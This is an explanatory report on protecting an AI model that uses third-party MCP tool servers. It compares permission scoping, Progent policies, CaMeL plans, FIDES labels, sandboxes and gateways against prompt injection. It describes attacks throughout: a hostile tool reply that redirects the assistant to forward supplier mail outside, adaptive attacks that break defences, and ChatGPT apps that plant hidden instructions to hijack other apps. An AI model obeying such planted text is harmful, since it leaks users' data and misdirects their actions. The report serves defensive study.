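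Companies can also use Enterprise-Managed Authorization. Descope notes that the July 2026 revision made it an official MCP extension. An employee logs in through the company's login service, which checks company policy and gives the assistant's client a signed statement for a particular tool server. The tool server's authorization server then exchanges the statement for an access token. Employees no longer face a separate consent screen for every server, and an administrator can block new tokens for a server across the company. But an administrator can also approve too much access for everyone at once. The extension governs only the assistant's access to the converter, not the converter's accounting credential.

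### Working out the smallest set of permissions

Somebody still has to decide which permissions a task needs. Zhu and colleagues' system, MiniScope, calculates this:

1. It reads each service's documentation to learn which operations each scope allows.
2. The agent submits a plan of the tool calls it wants to make.
3. MiniScope finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers every planned call, where a scope's cost is the number of operations it allows.
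4. The user approves any new scopes once, for the session or permanently.
5. A checker between the agent and the services refuses calls outside the approved scopes.

Step 3 has to consider all the calls together, because choosing the narrowest scope for each one can permit more operations in total than necessary. Suppose one call works with scope A or C, and another with B or C. If A and B each allow three operations, with none in common, and C allows five, then choosing A and B permits six operations, while choosing C for both calls permits five. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 operations work with any of several scopes.

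The researchers tested MiniScope on artificial requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Notion. It added 1–6% to the time an agent took. When they asked language models to choose the permissions instead, the leading commercial models found the smallest set in 70–83% of cases and the open models in 20–34%. The commercial models' errors usually gave the agent too much access rather than too little, so a user would have had no reason to notice them.

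The calculation assumes that a scope with fewer operations is safer. For the BigQuery task, MiniScope would choose the scope with 286 operations over the one with 565, although only the smaller one allows changes to data. Xu shows that similar choices arise for about 30% of tasks built from Microsoft's tables and 3% of those built from Google's, where several sufficient sets exist and none is contained in another. Someone has to decide which risk matters most before any calculation can settle which set is smallest. MiniScope leaves that decision to developers, who can change the formula. Xu suggests showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, which is sensible for an administrator but probably too much for a bookkeeper.

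Newer models choose permissions better when they have a list of options. Xu gave six of them 1,708 decisions of this kind. In 99% of them, the models picked a set of permissions that contained no smaller alternative. But in 22.1%, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures. Picking from a list is easier than assembling a set, so these figures don't show how much models have improved since the MiniScope tests.

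MiniScope also doesn't restrict what an assistant does within an approved scope. If the assistant may send mail, an attacker can still trick it into sending the wrong message. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes PAuth, which derives permission for specific operations and their arguments from the user's request, so a permission could cover just one payment to one supplier. In tests on the AgentDojo benchmark and a separate deployment, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call. Results on fixed tests are weak evidence of how PAuth would handle unclear requests, which people often make. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that dividing a task into permissions can be ambiguous, and that manipulated text may lead to a broader permission than the user intended.

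None of this research protects the firm if the converter misuses its own credential. MiniScope guarantees its limits only for services whose tools work as described. It would keep a hostile converter from widening the assistant's access to the mail server, but it cannot affect requests that the vendor's machines send to the ledger.

### Whether narrow scopes mean more prompts

One objection to narrow permissions is that the user has to approve something each time the agent needs more access. Anthropic's testers let most of the dangerous commands through, so users who are asked more often may answer less carefully. A firm might reasonably prefer to grant broad access once and review the logs.

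The number of prompts depends heavily on how permissions are grouped. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that between 18% and 60% of requests led to a prompt, depending on the type of user. That is 90 to 300 prompts per 500 requests, which is a lot for one application. But a security-conscious user, played by a language model, saw a quarter as many prompts as under a system that asked about each operation separately. The other simulated users followed fixed rules, and a language model wrote all the requests, so the comparison between the two systems is more reliable than the totals.

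Broad permission requests also inconvenience users. MCP's maintainers warn that users abandon a login when the consent screen lists too many permissions, and that revoking an all-purpose token interrupts every task that depends on it. The maintainers let servers bundle permissions that people commonly use together, which reduces prompts but grants some excess access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring wrongly refused calls and the burden on users as well as prevented attacks. Without those measurements, a design can look secure simply because it refuses many calls.

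The objection is strongest for open-ended work such as programming, where an agent may need access to any of a dozen projects in an afternoon. It is weak for the firm because the invoice task is the same every week. The bookkeeper can choose one repository and read-only access at registration and never see another prompt about it. A draft-only credential for the converter would work the same way. The firm should narrow the permissions for its routine work first and accept step-up prompts for the exceptions.

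The mail token is harder to narrow. To answer suppliers, the assistant needs permission to send, and a scope that allows sending covers messages to an attacker as well as to a supplier. Telling them apart requires checking each message's recipient before it is sent.

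## Rules in the host that limit each tool call

The host can check the recipient of each message before the client sends it. Unlike the mail server, the host has the bookkeeper's request and a record of which server supplied each piece of text.

Researchers have built systems in which an ordinary program in the host decides whether a tool call goes ahead. Some check each call against a list of rules, some commit to a plan before the model reads any outside text, and some track where data came from. Each kind can be tested against the converter's hostile reply, which contains a passage about forwarding supplier correspondence to an outside address, on the assumption that the passage completely misleads the model.

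### Policies for individual calls

A per-call policy lists the tools an agent may use and the values their arguments may take. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, designed a small language for such policies. If the firm lets its assistant answer two suppliers, the rule looks like this in slightly simplified notation:

```text
allow send_email when { to in ["billing@paper.example", "accounts@ink.example"] }
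```

Before each call, the host replaces `to` with the actual recipient and evaluates the condition. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and the host blocks any call that matches no rule. The misled assistant's message to `archive@outside.example` matches no rule, so the host returns an error, and the assistant can continue with the invoices.

Writing such rules for every request would take longer than doing the work by hand. Progent therefore has a language model write them:

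1. Before the assistant reads any outside text, the policy model reads the bookkeeper's request and the list of tools and writes a policy for this task.
2. When a tool result contains relevant new information, the policy model may propose a changed policy.
3. A solver, which is a program for checking logical conditions, determines whether the new policy allows any call that the old one did not.
4. If it doesn't, the host applies the change automatically. If it does, the change needs approval.

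If the converter's passage leads the policy model to add the outside address, the solver finds a call that the new policy allows but the old one would have blocked. The host then waits for approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging applications with planted instructions. With Progent, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks as before. In these tests, Shi and colleagues approved every proposed policy expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval.

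Most of the failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. This matters for third-party servers because their operators choose their tools' names and descriptions.

Progent did less well with a weaker model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested it with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B on part of AgentDojo. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, but it also cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

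Later systems vary the design. *Sapien* (2026) has a model write one policy before the task begins, and the host reports refusals to the agent instead of the user. *Trident* (2026) uses policies that describe permitted sequences of calls, so a rule can allow a tool at one point in a task and refuse it at another.

### Capabilities and fixed plans

A per-call policy checks a name the model wrote, such as an email address. A capability, Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, is instead an unforgeable reference that carries its own permission. A program can act only on objects for which it has received a reference. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described capabilities in 1966 for programs sharing one computer. Mark Miller's thesis *Robust Composition* (2006) developed them for programs whose authors don't trust one another. The holder of a reference can pass on a narrower one, such as one that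 permits only a single read of a file.

In an MCP tool call, by contrast, the model writes a recipient or a message number as text, and the mail server acts on it with the token's full authority. In a pure capability design, the host would give the assistant references to this week's twelve invoice messages, each usable for one call to the converter. The converter's passage might still mislead the model, but the model would have no reference to the other 19,988 messages or to a sending tool. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies capabilities to coding agents and cites Miller's thesis and Hardy's account of the confused deputy.

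Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from 2025, adapts part of this idea to language models. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, it divides the work between two models. A planning model reads the bookkeeper's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and returns data in a fixed format. For the invoices, the program might be:

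```python
messages = search_mail(folder="invoices", since="Monday")
for message in messages:
    invoice = query_ai_assistant(f"Extract the invoice from: {message}", Invoice)
    result = convert_invoice(invoice_text=invoice.text)
    print(result)
```

An interpreter runs the program and makes the calls. The converter's passage ends up in `result`, which the planning model never reads, and no line of the program sends mail. The attack therefore fails, even though reading the passage would have misled the model.

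A fixed plan doesn't protect the data that passes through it. Suppose the bookkeeper also wanted a confirmation sent to each supplier, and the program took the address from the supplier's email. A hostile email could supply a different address, and the program would use it in an otherwise correct call. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. A policy function checks these records before each call and could, for instance, refuse to send anything to an address that came from an email.

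These records, called capabilities in CaMeL, are labels on data, whereas Dennis and Van Horn's capabilities were references to objects. In this respect CaMeL is closer to information-flow control.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an agent without protection. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens (the units in which providers count and bill text) and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the unprotected agent.

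Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it runs. The check can reject a plan whose forbidden call would come only after several expensive steps, and give the planning model feedback on what to repair. It simplifies loops, so it may also reject some safe plans.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control lets the origin and sensitivity of data decide which calls may go ahead. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of permitted readers. The firm's data might carry these labels:

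| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeper's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| A supplier's email | Untrusted | Bookkeeper, supplier |
| The converter's reply | Untrusted | Bookkeeper, vendor |
| A summary of the email and the reply | Untrusted | Bookkeeper |

The last row shows how labels spread. Data derived from several sources is untrusted if any source was, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result:

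```text
{bookkeeper, supplier} ∩ {bookkeeper, vendor} = {bookkeeper}
```

The host can't tell which part of its context influenced a model's output, so the output inherits the labels of everything in the context.

FIDES uses two main rules. The model must have chosen any consequential action, such as sending mail, in a trusted context. If a call sends data out, every recipient must be among the data's permitted readers. Once the model has read the converter's reply, its context is untrusted, and the host refuses the message to the outside address. In terms of Willison's lethal trifecta, the agent loses the ability to send data out once it has read untrusted text. The trusted-context rule also blocks the bookkeeper's intended reply to the supplier.

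To avoid such refusals, FIDES stores untrusted results in variables and shows the model only the variable names, such as `#convert_invoice_0`. The model can pass a variable to another tool without reading it, or have an isolated model answer a question about it. If the answer can only be yes or no, hostile text can influence at most one bit, and a policy may allow that. The model can also read the variable itself, but its context then becomes untrusted for the rest of the task.

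Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Labels and rules, without variables | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
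| FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding text in variables let the agent complete many tasks that labels alone had blocked, except in travel, where GPT-4o often used the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's result on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. The tests did not include the restriction to yes-or-no answers.

FIDES has since moved from research into a product for developers. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced its release in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents, on 20 May. Confidentiality labels there can be public, private or tied to a user's identity, according to Microsoft's documentation. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes for the coding agent GitHub Copilot CLI and for MCP. The firm would benefit only if the maker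 of its assistant used such a toolkit and labelled the firm's data correctly.

### Copying mail into the invoice field

The designs differ more on the attacker's other route, which is to have the assistant paste mail into its next `convert_invoice` call. The firm allows this tool, and its argument is free text.

| Design | Message to an outside address | Other mail pasted into `invoice_text` |
|---|---|---|
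| Per-call policy | Blocked, because the address isn't on the list | Usually allowed |
| Fixed plan | Not in the program | Not in the program |
| Labels | Blocked once the model has read the reply | Blocked once the model has read the reply, unless the vendor may read that mail |

Progent's proxy checks the name and arguments of each call, but Narisetty and colleagues point out that it doesn't track where the arguments came from. It can't distinguish the text of an invoice from the text of another email unless a condition happens to separate them.

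Labels let the host release an invoice while keeping the rest of the mailbox private. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) permits a call that sends data out if it meets either of FIDES's two rules. The assistant can send the converter an invoice because the bookkeeper's request led to the call, even though the vendor isn't among the email's permitted readers. Once the model has read the converter's reply, that justification no longer applies, so the host refuses to send the vendor any mail the vendor isn't permitted to read.

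### What the rules guarantee and what tests measure

A rule that blocks a call will block it however many times an attacker tries, whereas a model that resists hostile text at first may follow it after repeated attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, in which the attack success rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 63.0% with a hundred. But each design guarantees only a narrow property, and only under certain conditions.

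| Design | Guaranteed | Conditions | Known only from tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | No call outside the current policy, and no wider policy without approval | Every call passes through the check | Whether the policy fits the task |
| CaMeL | Outside text can't add a call to the program | The user's request is genuine | Whether the program does what the user wanted |
| FIDES | No call that requires a trusted context once untrusted text is in the context, and no direct flow of data to people who may not read it | Labels and policies are correct | How many tasks the agent can still complete |

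Some information can leak despite these guarantees. If an agent makes a call only when a secret document contains a certain word, anyone who can observe the call learns something about the document. FIDES doesn't prevent such indirect flows, because Costa and colleagues considered a rule against them too restrictive. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two similar leaks that work, one of which uses errors that an attacker triggers. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python's error handling and loose typing make a plan's data flows difficult to analyse in advance.

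The attack success rates are less certain than the guarantees, because most tests use attacks that predate the defence. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter for hostile text stopped every fixed attack in one GitHub test with GPT-4o-mini, but 11.7% of newly generated attacks succeeded. Earlier researchers had adapted their attacks to twelve defences that work on the model or its text and broken all of them, most in over 90% of cases.

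Narisetty and colleagues tried this against Progent by disguising a harmful action as a necessary step, so that the policy model would allow it. The adapted attack succeeded in 2.6% of cases, compared with 4.2% for the ordinary attack. This is weak evidence of robustness, because they used only one handwritten attack, and its milder wording may have made the agent less likely to obey.

Newer results are less encouraging for agents that work through a command shell. *INFUSE* (2026) tested simplified versions of CaMeL and Progent with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 200 combinations of attack and task. Neither produced a reduction in successful attacks that was distinguishable from chance, though this result covers only the simplified versions. The rules may have failed because a shell command reaches the tool as a single piece of text, with little structure to check. Rules should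 work better for the converter and the mail server, which have separate fields for recipients and contents.

### Tasks whose plan depends on outside text

If the bookkeeper asks the assistant to do whatever the auditor's latest email requests, the required tool calls depend on an untrusted email, and the host can't determine them in advance. A design that ignores instructions in outside text will fail at this task, even if the email is genuine.

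*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 such tasks among AgentDojo's 97. *DRIFT* (2025) also identified six and reports that CaMeL completed none of them. Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that each require the agent to revise its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from outside, such as a request to log in before paying. The table gives percentages for two of the models they tested, with task completion measured without an attack.

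| Defence | Tasks, GPT-4o | Successful attacks, GPT-4o | Tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Successful attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 37.8 | 51.7 | 20.6 |
| DRIFT | 30.0 | 0.8 | 36.7 | 1.1 |
| Progent | 6.7 | 1.7 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

CaMeL's perfect security score means little here because the agent completed no tasks, which left an attacker little to exploit. DRIFT also plans in advance, but a second component checks departures from the plan, which lets the agent complete some of the tasks.

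The test favours flexible agents. Every task required replanning, and the researchers told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, the usual remedy for a blocked call. Most of the models in the main comparison were also old, although Li and colleagues report that the defences performed poorly with GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 too. A firm's ordinary work probably lies between the two benchmarks.

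How much labels reduce an agent's usefulness also depends on the work. In Costa and colleagues' classification of AgentDojo, the right calls depended on the content of tool results in 5% of office tasks but in about 43% of banking and Slack tasks. Many of the blocked banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. Blocking the payment is frustrating if the file is genuine, but a rule that allowed it would also allow a payment based on instructions in a forged file.

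The weekly invoice run needs the same few calls each time, so a fixed plan suits it well. The bookkeeper could read the auditor's email and type the request, which makes it a trusted instruction. This takes a minute and keeps the firm's protection in place.

### Who writes the policies and labels

A strict check enforces a bad policy as reliably as a good one. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile tool results may lead its update mechanism to loosen them. Li and colleagues found that when a model wrote the policies, Progent struggled to assign the right permissions among larger sets of tools, and its errors accumulated over long tasks until it blocked almost everything useful.

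In *Trident*, an administrator writes a root policy for all tasks, including trusted lists such as the suppliers on file. A model then writes a narrower policy for each request. An approved call may exceed the narrower policy but not the root policy. For the firm, the root policy could restrict outgoing mail to suppliers on file, and neither the assistant nor a hurried bookkeeper could override it.

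*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends setting limits at several levels. A host can restrict which tools the model sees, whether the current step may use them, which arguments they accept and how much of a result returns to the model. For example, if the host passed on only an entry number and an amount from the converter's reply, the hostile passage would not reach the model.

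Someone also has to assign the labels. Narisetty and colleagues warn that FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it, and that hostile text a user pastes into a request looks like the user's own words. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers suggest that a client could use annotations to decide when to treat a session as tainted, but a hostile converter could supply false ones. The host should therefore label everything from a third-party server as untrusted by default, regardless of how the server describes itself.

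For three servers and one routine task, handwritten policies are probably the best choice. On ASB, such policies reduced successful attacks to zero. A company with hundreds of tools and varied requests will need generated policies, and should put a fixed outer limit on them.

### When the user approves every exception

All three designs can pass a blocked call to the user, who may approve it without reading it. Kolluri and colleagues argue that labels reduce how often the host asks the user, because it needs to ask only about calls it can't show to be safe. They counted the approvals needed for the AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed. With o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential call needed about 48. Adding labels reduced this to 32, and FIDES reduced it to 19.

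Their own system, Prudentia, also tells the planning model about the labels and rules, so that the model can look for a permitted route. Prudentia completed 59.1% of the tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the agent without labels. On WASP, a benchmark of simulated GitLab and Reddit pages, it blocked every attack and needed no approvals. WASP's tasks were to comment or vote on a post, which the agent could do without reading any untrusted text.

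Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text instead of approving each call. If an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten prompts. The user then has only one decision to take seriously, but a mistake does more harm because endorsing the email also makes any hostile item in it trusted.

Kolluri and colleagues assume that users recognise and stop harmful calls, but Anthropic's testers blocked only about one dangerous command in seven. The number of prompts is therefore a poor guide to how safe the answers will be. Shi and colleagues' test with automatic approval is more informative, because Progent still stopped most attacks. The firm can also exclude some exceptions altogether. No invoice requires the assistant to email a stranger, so the host needn't give users the option to allow it.

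### Definitions written by the vendor

These designs protect mainly against hostile text that arrives during a task, on the assumption that the tools themselves are trustworthy. Costa and colleagues treat tool descriptions as trusted, and Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude tool poisoning. Progent's policy model reads the list of tools before it writes the first policy. In each case, a poisoned definition from the converter could influence the plan or the policy before the protection takes effect.

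The host's maker or an administrator can solve this by writing a short definition of `convert_invoice` and showing the model only that version. If the vendor's definition changes later, a hash comparison reveals the change, and someone can decide whether to update the host's version. This takes work for each tool, but it keeps the vendor's wording out of the part of the system that has to be trusted. Labelling the vendor's definition as untrusted would not solve the problem, because the planning model needs the definition from the start. Its context would be untrusted before its first call, and FIDES would refuse every consequential action.

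### Compromises beyond the host's reach

No policy, plan or label in the host can stop the attacker from using the accounting token directly from the vendor's machines, because the request doesn't pass through the host. Only the accounting system can reject it, so the token's scope and the firm's ability to revoke the token matter more here than any rule about the assistant's calls.

The host also can't control what the converter does with an invoice after a correct call. The host's labels may list the vendor as the only outside reader, but the host can't enforce that limit on the vendor's machines.

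Some attacks use only tool calls that the task requires. A forged invoice for 3,125 euros instead of 312.50 leads to a normal `convert_invoice` call with the wrong figure. A stricter policy could require every amount to come from a trusted source, but the assistant could not then book any emailed invoice without the bookkeeper's endorsement. Comparing invoices with orders would be a better check.

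Hostile text can also target the bookkeeper. The converter's reply might include a notice that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the assistant might repeat the notice in its report. Attacks that affect only the text an agent produces are outside the scope of both Progent and CaMeL. A host could show which server supplied the notice, but the bookkeeper would still have to decide whether to believe it.

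Rules on tool calls also don't restrict what a local server's process can do. Shi and colleagues describe a related gap in their proxy, which doesn't cover tools built into the agent.

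## Isolating the server and placing a gateway in front of it

The operating system can confine a local server's process no matter how badly the model misjudges the text it reads. Suppose the vendor also offers the converter as a package that runs on the bookkeeper's own computer, and the latest release is malicious. Unless something confines the process, it can send customer files and saved passwords to the attacker before the assistant calls any tool.

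### Confining a local server

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a program. The table shows how four such limits would affect the hostile package, which needs to reach the accounting system to do its work.

| Limit | What the package loses | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Files: its own folder only | The customer files, and the chance to alter other programs | Read every invoice it receives |
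| Environment: no inherited variables | Keys that belong to the user's other programs | Use its own accounting key |
| Network: `ledger.example.com` only | Direct contact with the attacker | Post false entries to the ledger |
| Computing: a fixed share of processor and memory | The ability to overload the computer | Run within its share |

Environment variables are named values that a new process normally inherits from the program that started it, and developers often keep keys in them. A host can start a server with almost no environment variables and add only those the server needs.

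The file and network limits depend on each other. A process that can write anywhere could alter a program outside the sandbox that has unrestricted internet access. Even together, the limits would not have stopped `postmark-mcp`, which sent its stolen copies through Postmark, the one service it had to reach.

The Model Context Protocol's security guidance recommends a sandbox for local servers but doesn't require one, and hosts differ in what they provide. VS Code gained a sandbox for local servers in its March 2026 releases, as GitHub (2026) announced. It works only on macOS and Linux, and the user has to switch it on for each server. With the settings in VS Code's *MCP configuration reference*, the bookkeeper could confine the package like this:

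```json
{
  "servers": {
    "invoiceConverter": {
      "type": "stdio",
      "command": "node",
      "args": ["/opt/invoice-converter/server.js"],
      "sandboxEnabled": true,
      "sandbox": {
        "filesystem": {
          "allowWrite": ["${workspaceFolder}/invoices"],
          "denyRead": ["${userHome}/.ssh", "${userHome}/Customers"]
        },
        "network": { "allowedDomains": ["ledger.example.com"] }
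      }
    }
  }
}
```

These settings can forbid reading a folder but can't restrict reading to certain folders, so the user has to think of every folder worth hiding. Switching on the sandbox also makes VS Code approve the server's tool calls automatically, because the server runs in a controlled environment. That environment protects the computer but not the user's online accounts. A sandboxed mail server can still send mail, and the user no longer sees a prompt before each message.

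According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not tool servers. Users can also confine the servers by running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine, though Anthropic warns that any permitted network access can still leak data the agent can read. Anthropic has also released an open-source sandbox that can wrap a single server. In February 2026, Claude Desktop's extensions, which install a local server with one click, ran with full system privileges and no sandbox at all, according to LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. Anthropic declined to change this at the time.

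Docker's MCP Toolkit has stricter defaults. It runs each server in its own container with one processor, 2 GB of memory and no access to the user's files unless the user grants it. It also blocks tool requests that contain secrets such as keys. Such a filter can recognise a key by its format but would have trouble recognising a confidential supplier list. Docker's listed protections don't include a default limit on which sites a server may contact, so users should add one.

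### What a customer can limit at a remote server

The firm can't sandbox the converter, because it runs on the vendor's machines. The firm can control only what it sends, which credentials the vendor receives and how quickly it can revoke them.

Microsoft says that in its internal practice, it sends third-party servers only the fields a task needs and never the whole conversation. The firm could likewise send the converter only an invoice's number, date, amount and category, leaving out the supplier's bank details and covering letter. An attacker who later copied the vendor's stored data would then get less, though the firm can't take back anything it has already sent.

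Credentials need the same care on the first day, when the bookkeeper approves the accounting token's scope. How quickly access can be revoked depends mostly on preparation. If the bookkeeper notices a false entry at nine but doesn't find the right settings page until noon, the attacker keeps access for three more hours. Writing down in advance where to revoke each server's access takes almost no effort and can prevent this delay.

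If the vendor offers a package, the firm could run it on a machine it rents, in a container that can reach only the accounting system. This gives the privacy of a local server without putting the vendor's code on the bookkeeper's computer, but someone at the firm has to install updates and maintain the machine.

### What a gateway does with a call

A gateway is a service between hosts and tool servers that checks, limits and logs every call. If the firm had one, a call to the converter would pass through it as follows:

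1. The assistant's client sends the call to the gateway, which checks the client's token and identifies the bookkeeper.
2. The gateway checks that `convert_invoice` is on the list of tools the bookkeeper may use.
3. It compares the converter's current tool definitions with hashes of the approved ones, and holds the call if they differ.
4. It exchanges the bookkeeper's token for a short-lived one that only the converter accepts, and forwards the call.
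5. It records the user, the tool, the time and the outcome, with an identifier that also appears in the assistant's log.

An administrator can also shut off the converter for all staff at once, after which the gateway refuses every call to it.

The July 2026 revision makes some of this easier. Requests to remote servers must now name the method and the tool in HTTP headers, so a gateway can sort and limit calls without reading the message body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Google, which helped design the headers, adds that a server rejects a request if its headers and body don't match. A gateway that enforces security rules should also check this, because a hostile server could skip the check. The gateway must still read the body to enforce rules about arguments, such as a maximum amount.

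Microsoft gives the most detailed account from a company that runs such controls for its own staff. Employees choose from a list of vetted servers, each with a named owner and a written contract that sets out its tools and the data it touches. Before approving a server, reviewers check its dependencies, test it for poisoned definitions and confirm that it can contact only approved hosts. Clients compare tool definitions with the contract whenever they connect. If someone tries to use an unapproved server, Microsoft directs them to register it.

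Administrators can block destructive actions while still allowing reads, or slow down one client without ending its session. These partial measures are useful because people hesitate to stop everyone's work when they only suspect a problem.

Parts of the programme are still goals. Microsoft recommends but does not require that remote servers sit behind its gateway, and it is still working toward complete logs and automatic detection of unknown servers. It reports faster reviews and fewer unregistered servers but gives no figures. Microsoft also has a commercial interest, since the gateway in its guidance for other companies uses its Azure products.

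Employees can bypass a gateway by connecting to a server directly. GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025) describes a policy that restricts developers to servers on their company's list, but the default setting allows every server. A company that wants its gateway to cover all tool calls has to change that setting and block direct connections at its firewall. Microsoft plans to look for unregistered servers on laptops, in code repositories and in editors, because no single system lists them all.

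### Keeping secrets away from the agent and the server

A credential broker holds a secret and attaches it to outgoing requests, so the program making a request never sees it. GitHub uses this approach in Agentic Workflows, where agents do routine work on code repositories. All processes in an ordinary workflow on GitHub's machines can read the same configuration files and environment variables. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that hostile text could lead an agent to find a token there and publish it in a comment.

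GitHub therefore runs the agent in a container without secrets. A gateway in a separate container starts the tool servers, and only the gateway holds their credentials. Calls to the language model also need a token, so the agent sends them through a proxy that adds it.

The same method could keep the accounting key away from the local converter package. The package would send its request with a placeholder:

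```http
POST /entries HTTP/1.1
Host: ledger.example.com
Authorization: Bearer PLACEHOLDER
```

The broker replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request over an encrypted connection. It must do this only for requests to `ledger.example.com`, because otherwise the package could send a request to the attacker's server and the broker would add the key to it. All of the package's network traffic must also go through the broker.

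A broker prevents the theft of a key but not its misuse. The hostile package could still post false entries through the broker while it runs. GitHub's *Security Architecture* gives a similar warning about its model proxy, which doesn't check which program inside the agent's container is calling. But once the firm stops the package, the attacker has no key to use from elsewhere.

GitHub's design protects secrets from the agent more fully than from the tool servers, which still receive their own secrets as environment variables. The firm also cannot put a broker in front of the remote converter, because the vendor has to hold the accounting token on its own machines.

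An agent without secrets can still do harm through the tools it is allowed to use, so GitHub also delays the agent's writes. While the agent works, it can read from GitHub but can only propose changes. After it stops, an ordinary program removes secrets and unwanted links, and enforces limits such as a maximum of three proposed code changes per run. A second AI model then checks the results. Hostile text might mislead this model too, but it couldn't raise the limit.

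The firm could treat outgoing mail the same way. The host would hold the assistant's messages until the invoice run ends, then release only those addressed to known suppliers. The delay is harmless for a weekly task, but it would not suit work where the agent has to send a question and act on the answer.

### Interfaces supplied by servers

A server can now send the host a small web page, such as a form or a chart, as well as text, and the host displays the page in the conversation. The maintainers announced this feature, MCP Apps, in a Model Context Protocol (2025) post. The converter might send a page that shows the week's invoices with a button to approve each.

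The host displays the page in a sandboxed frame, so the page can't read the host's own page or cookies, according to the Model Context Protocol's description of the security model. The browser also blocks connections to any outside domain that isn't on the page's declared list. But the server's developer writes that list, as the Model Context Protocol's *CSP & CORS* shows. An attacker who controls the converter could add a domain to it, so the host should compare it with the approved list, as it does for tool definitions.

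The frame also does not cut the app off from the model. In *Confused ChatGPT*, Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) studied the apps that outside companies offer inside ChatGPT, which their developers run as MCP servers. ChatGPT's app directory grew from 122 apps in December 2025 to 888 by May 2026. An app's page can send a follow-up message to the model, and the message stays in the context that all connected apps share.

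In one demonstration, a hostile app planted an instruction to replace Tokyo with Osaka in hotel searches. When the user later asked an honest hotel app for a room in Tokyo, the model searched in Osaka. In another, the planted text made the model call a different app's tools without the user asking. The researchers tested both attacks on six ChatGPT models, up to GPT-5.5 Thinking. They also found two undocumented settings. One gave a message the same priority as the platform's own instructions, and the other hid the message from the user. OpenAI had received their report, but both settings still worked when the researchers published in June 2026.

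Removing follow-up messages altogether would break useful apps, such as a recipe app that uses one to ask the model about substitute ingredients. Reviewing apps before publication helps only partly, because some build the message from whatever their server returns at the time. The researchers suggest removing the undocumented settings and labelling each message with the app that sent it, but they regard this as a stopgap until platforms separate the apps' contexts. A host can also let users switch off server interfaces, as VS Code does. The firm would lose little by doing so, because the converter can post invoices without an interface.

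### When the gateway or platform itself fails

A service that holds credentials for many servers gives an attacker one place to steal them all. On 10 June 2025, the security company GitGuardian discovered a flaw that created this risk at Smithery, a registry that also hosts tool servers for their developers.

Smithery built each server from files that its developer submitted. One setting named the folder to build from, and Smithery didn't check that the folder belonged to the submitted project. GitGuardian's researchers submitted a test server that pointed to the folder above the project, which was the home directory of the account that ran the builds. They found a token there for Fly.io, the cloud company whose machines ran the servers.

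The token only had to allow storing finished builds, but it also allowed control of the machines. It gave the researchers access to an account with 3,243 applications, most of them hosted tool servers, and let them run commands on these with full privileges. On one server they recorded incoming traffic and found a customer's key for the Brave search service. An attacker could have done the same on the other servers and collected keys from thousands of customers.

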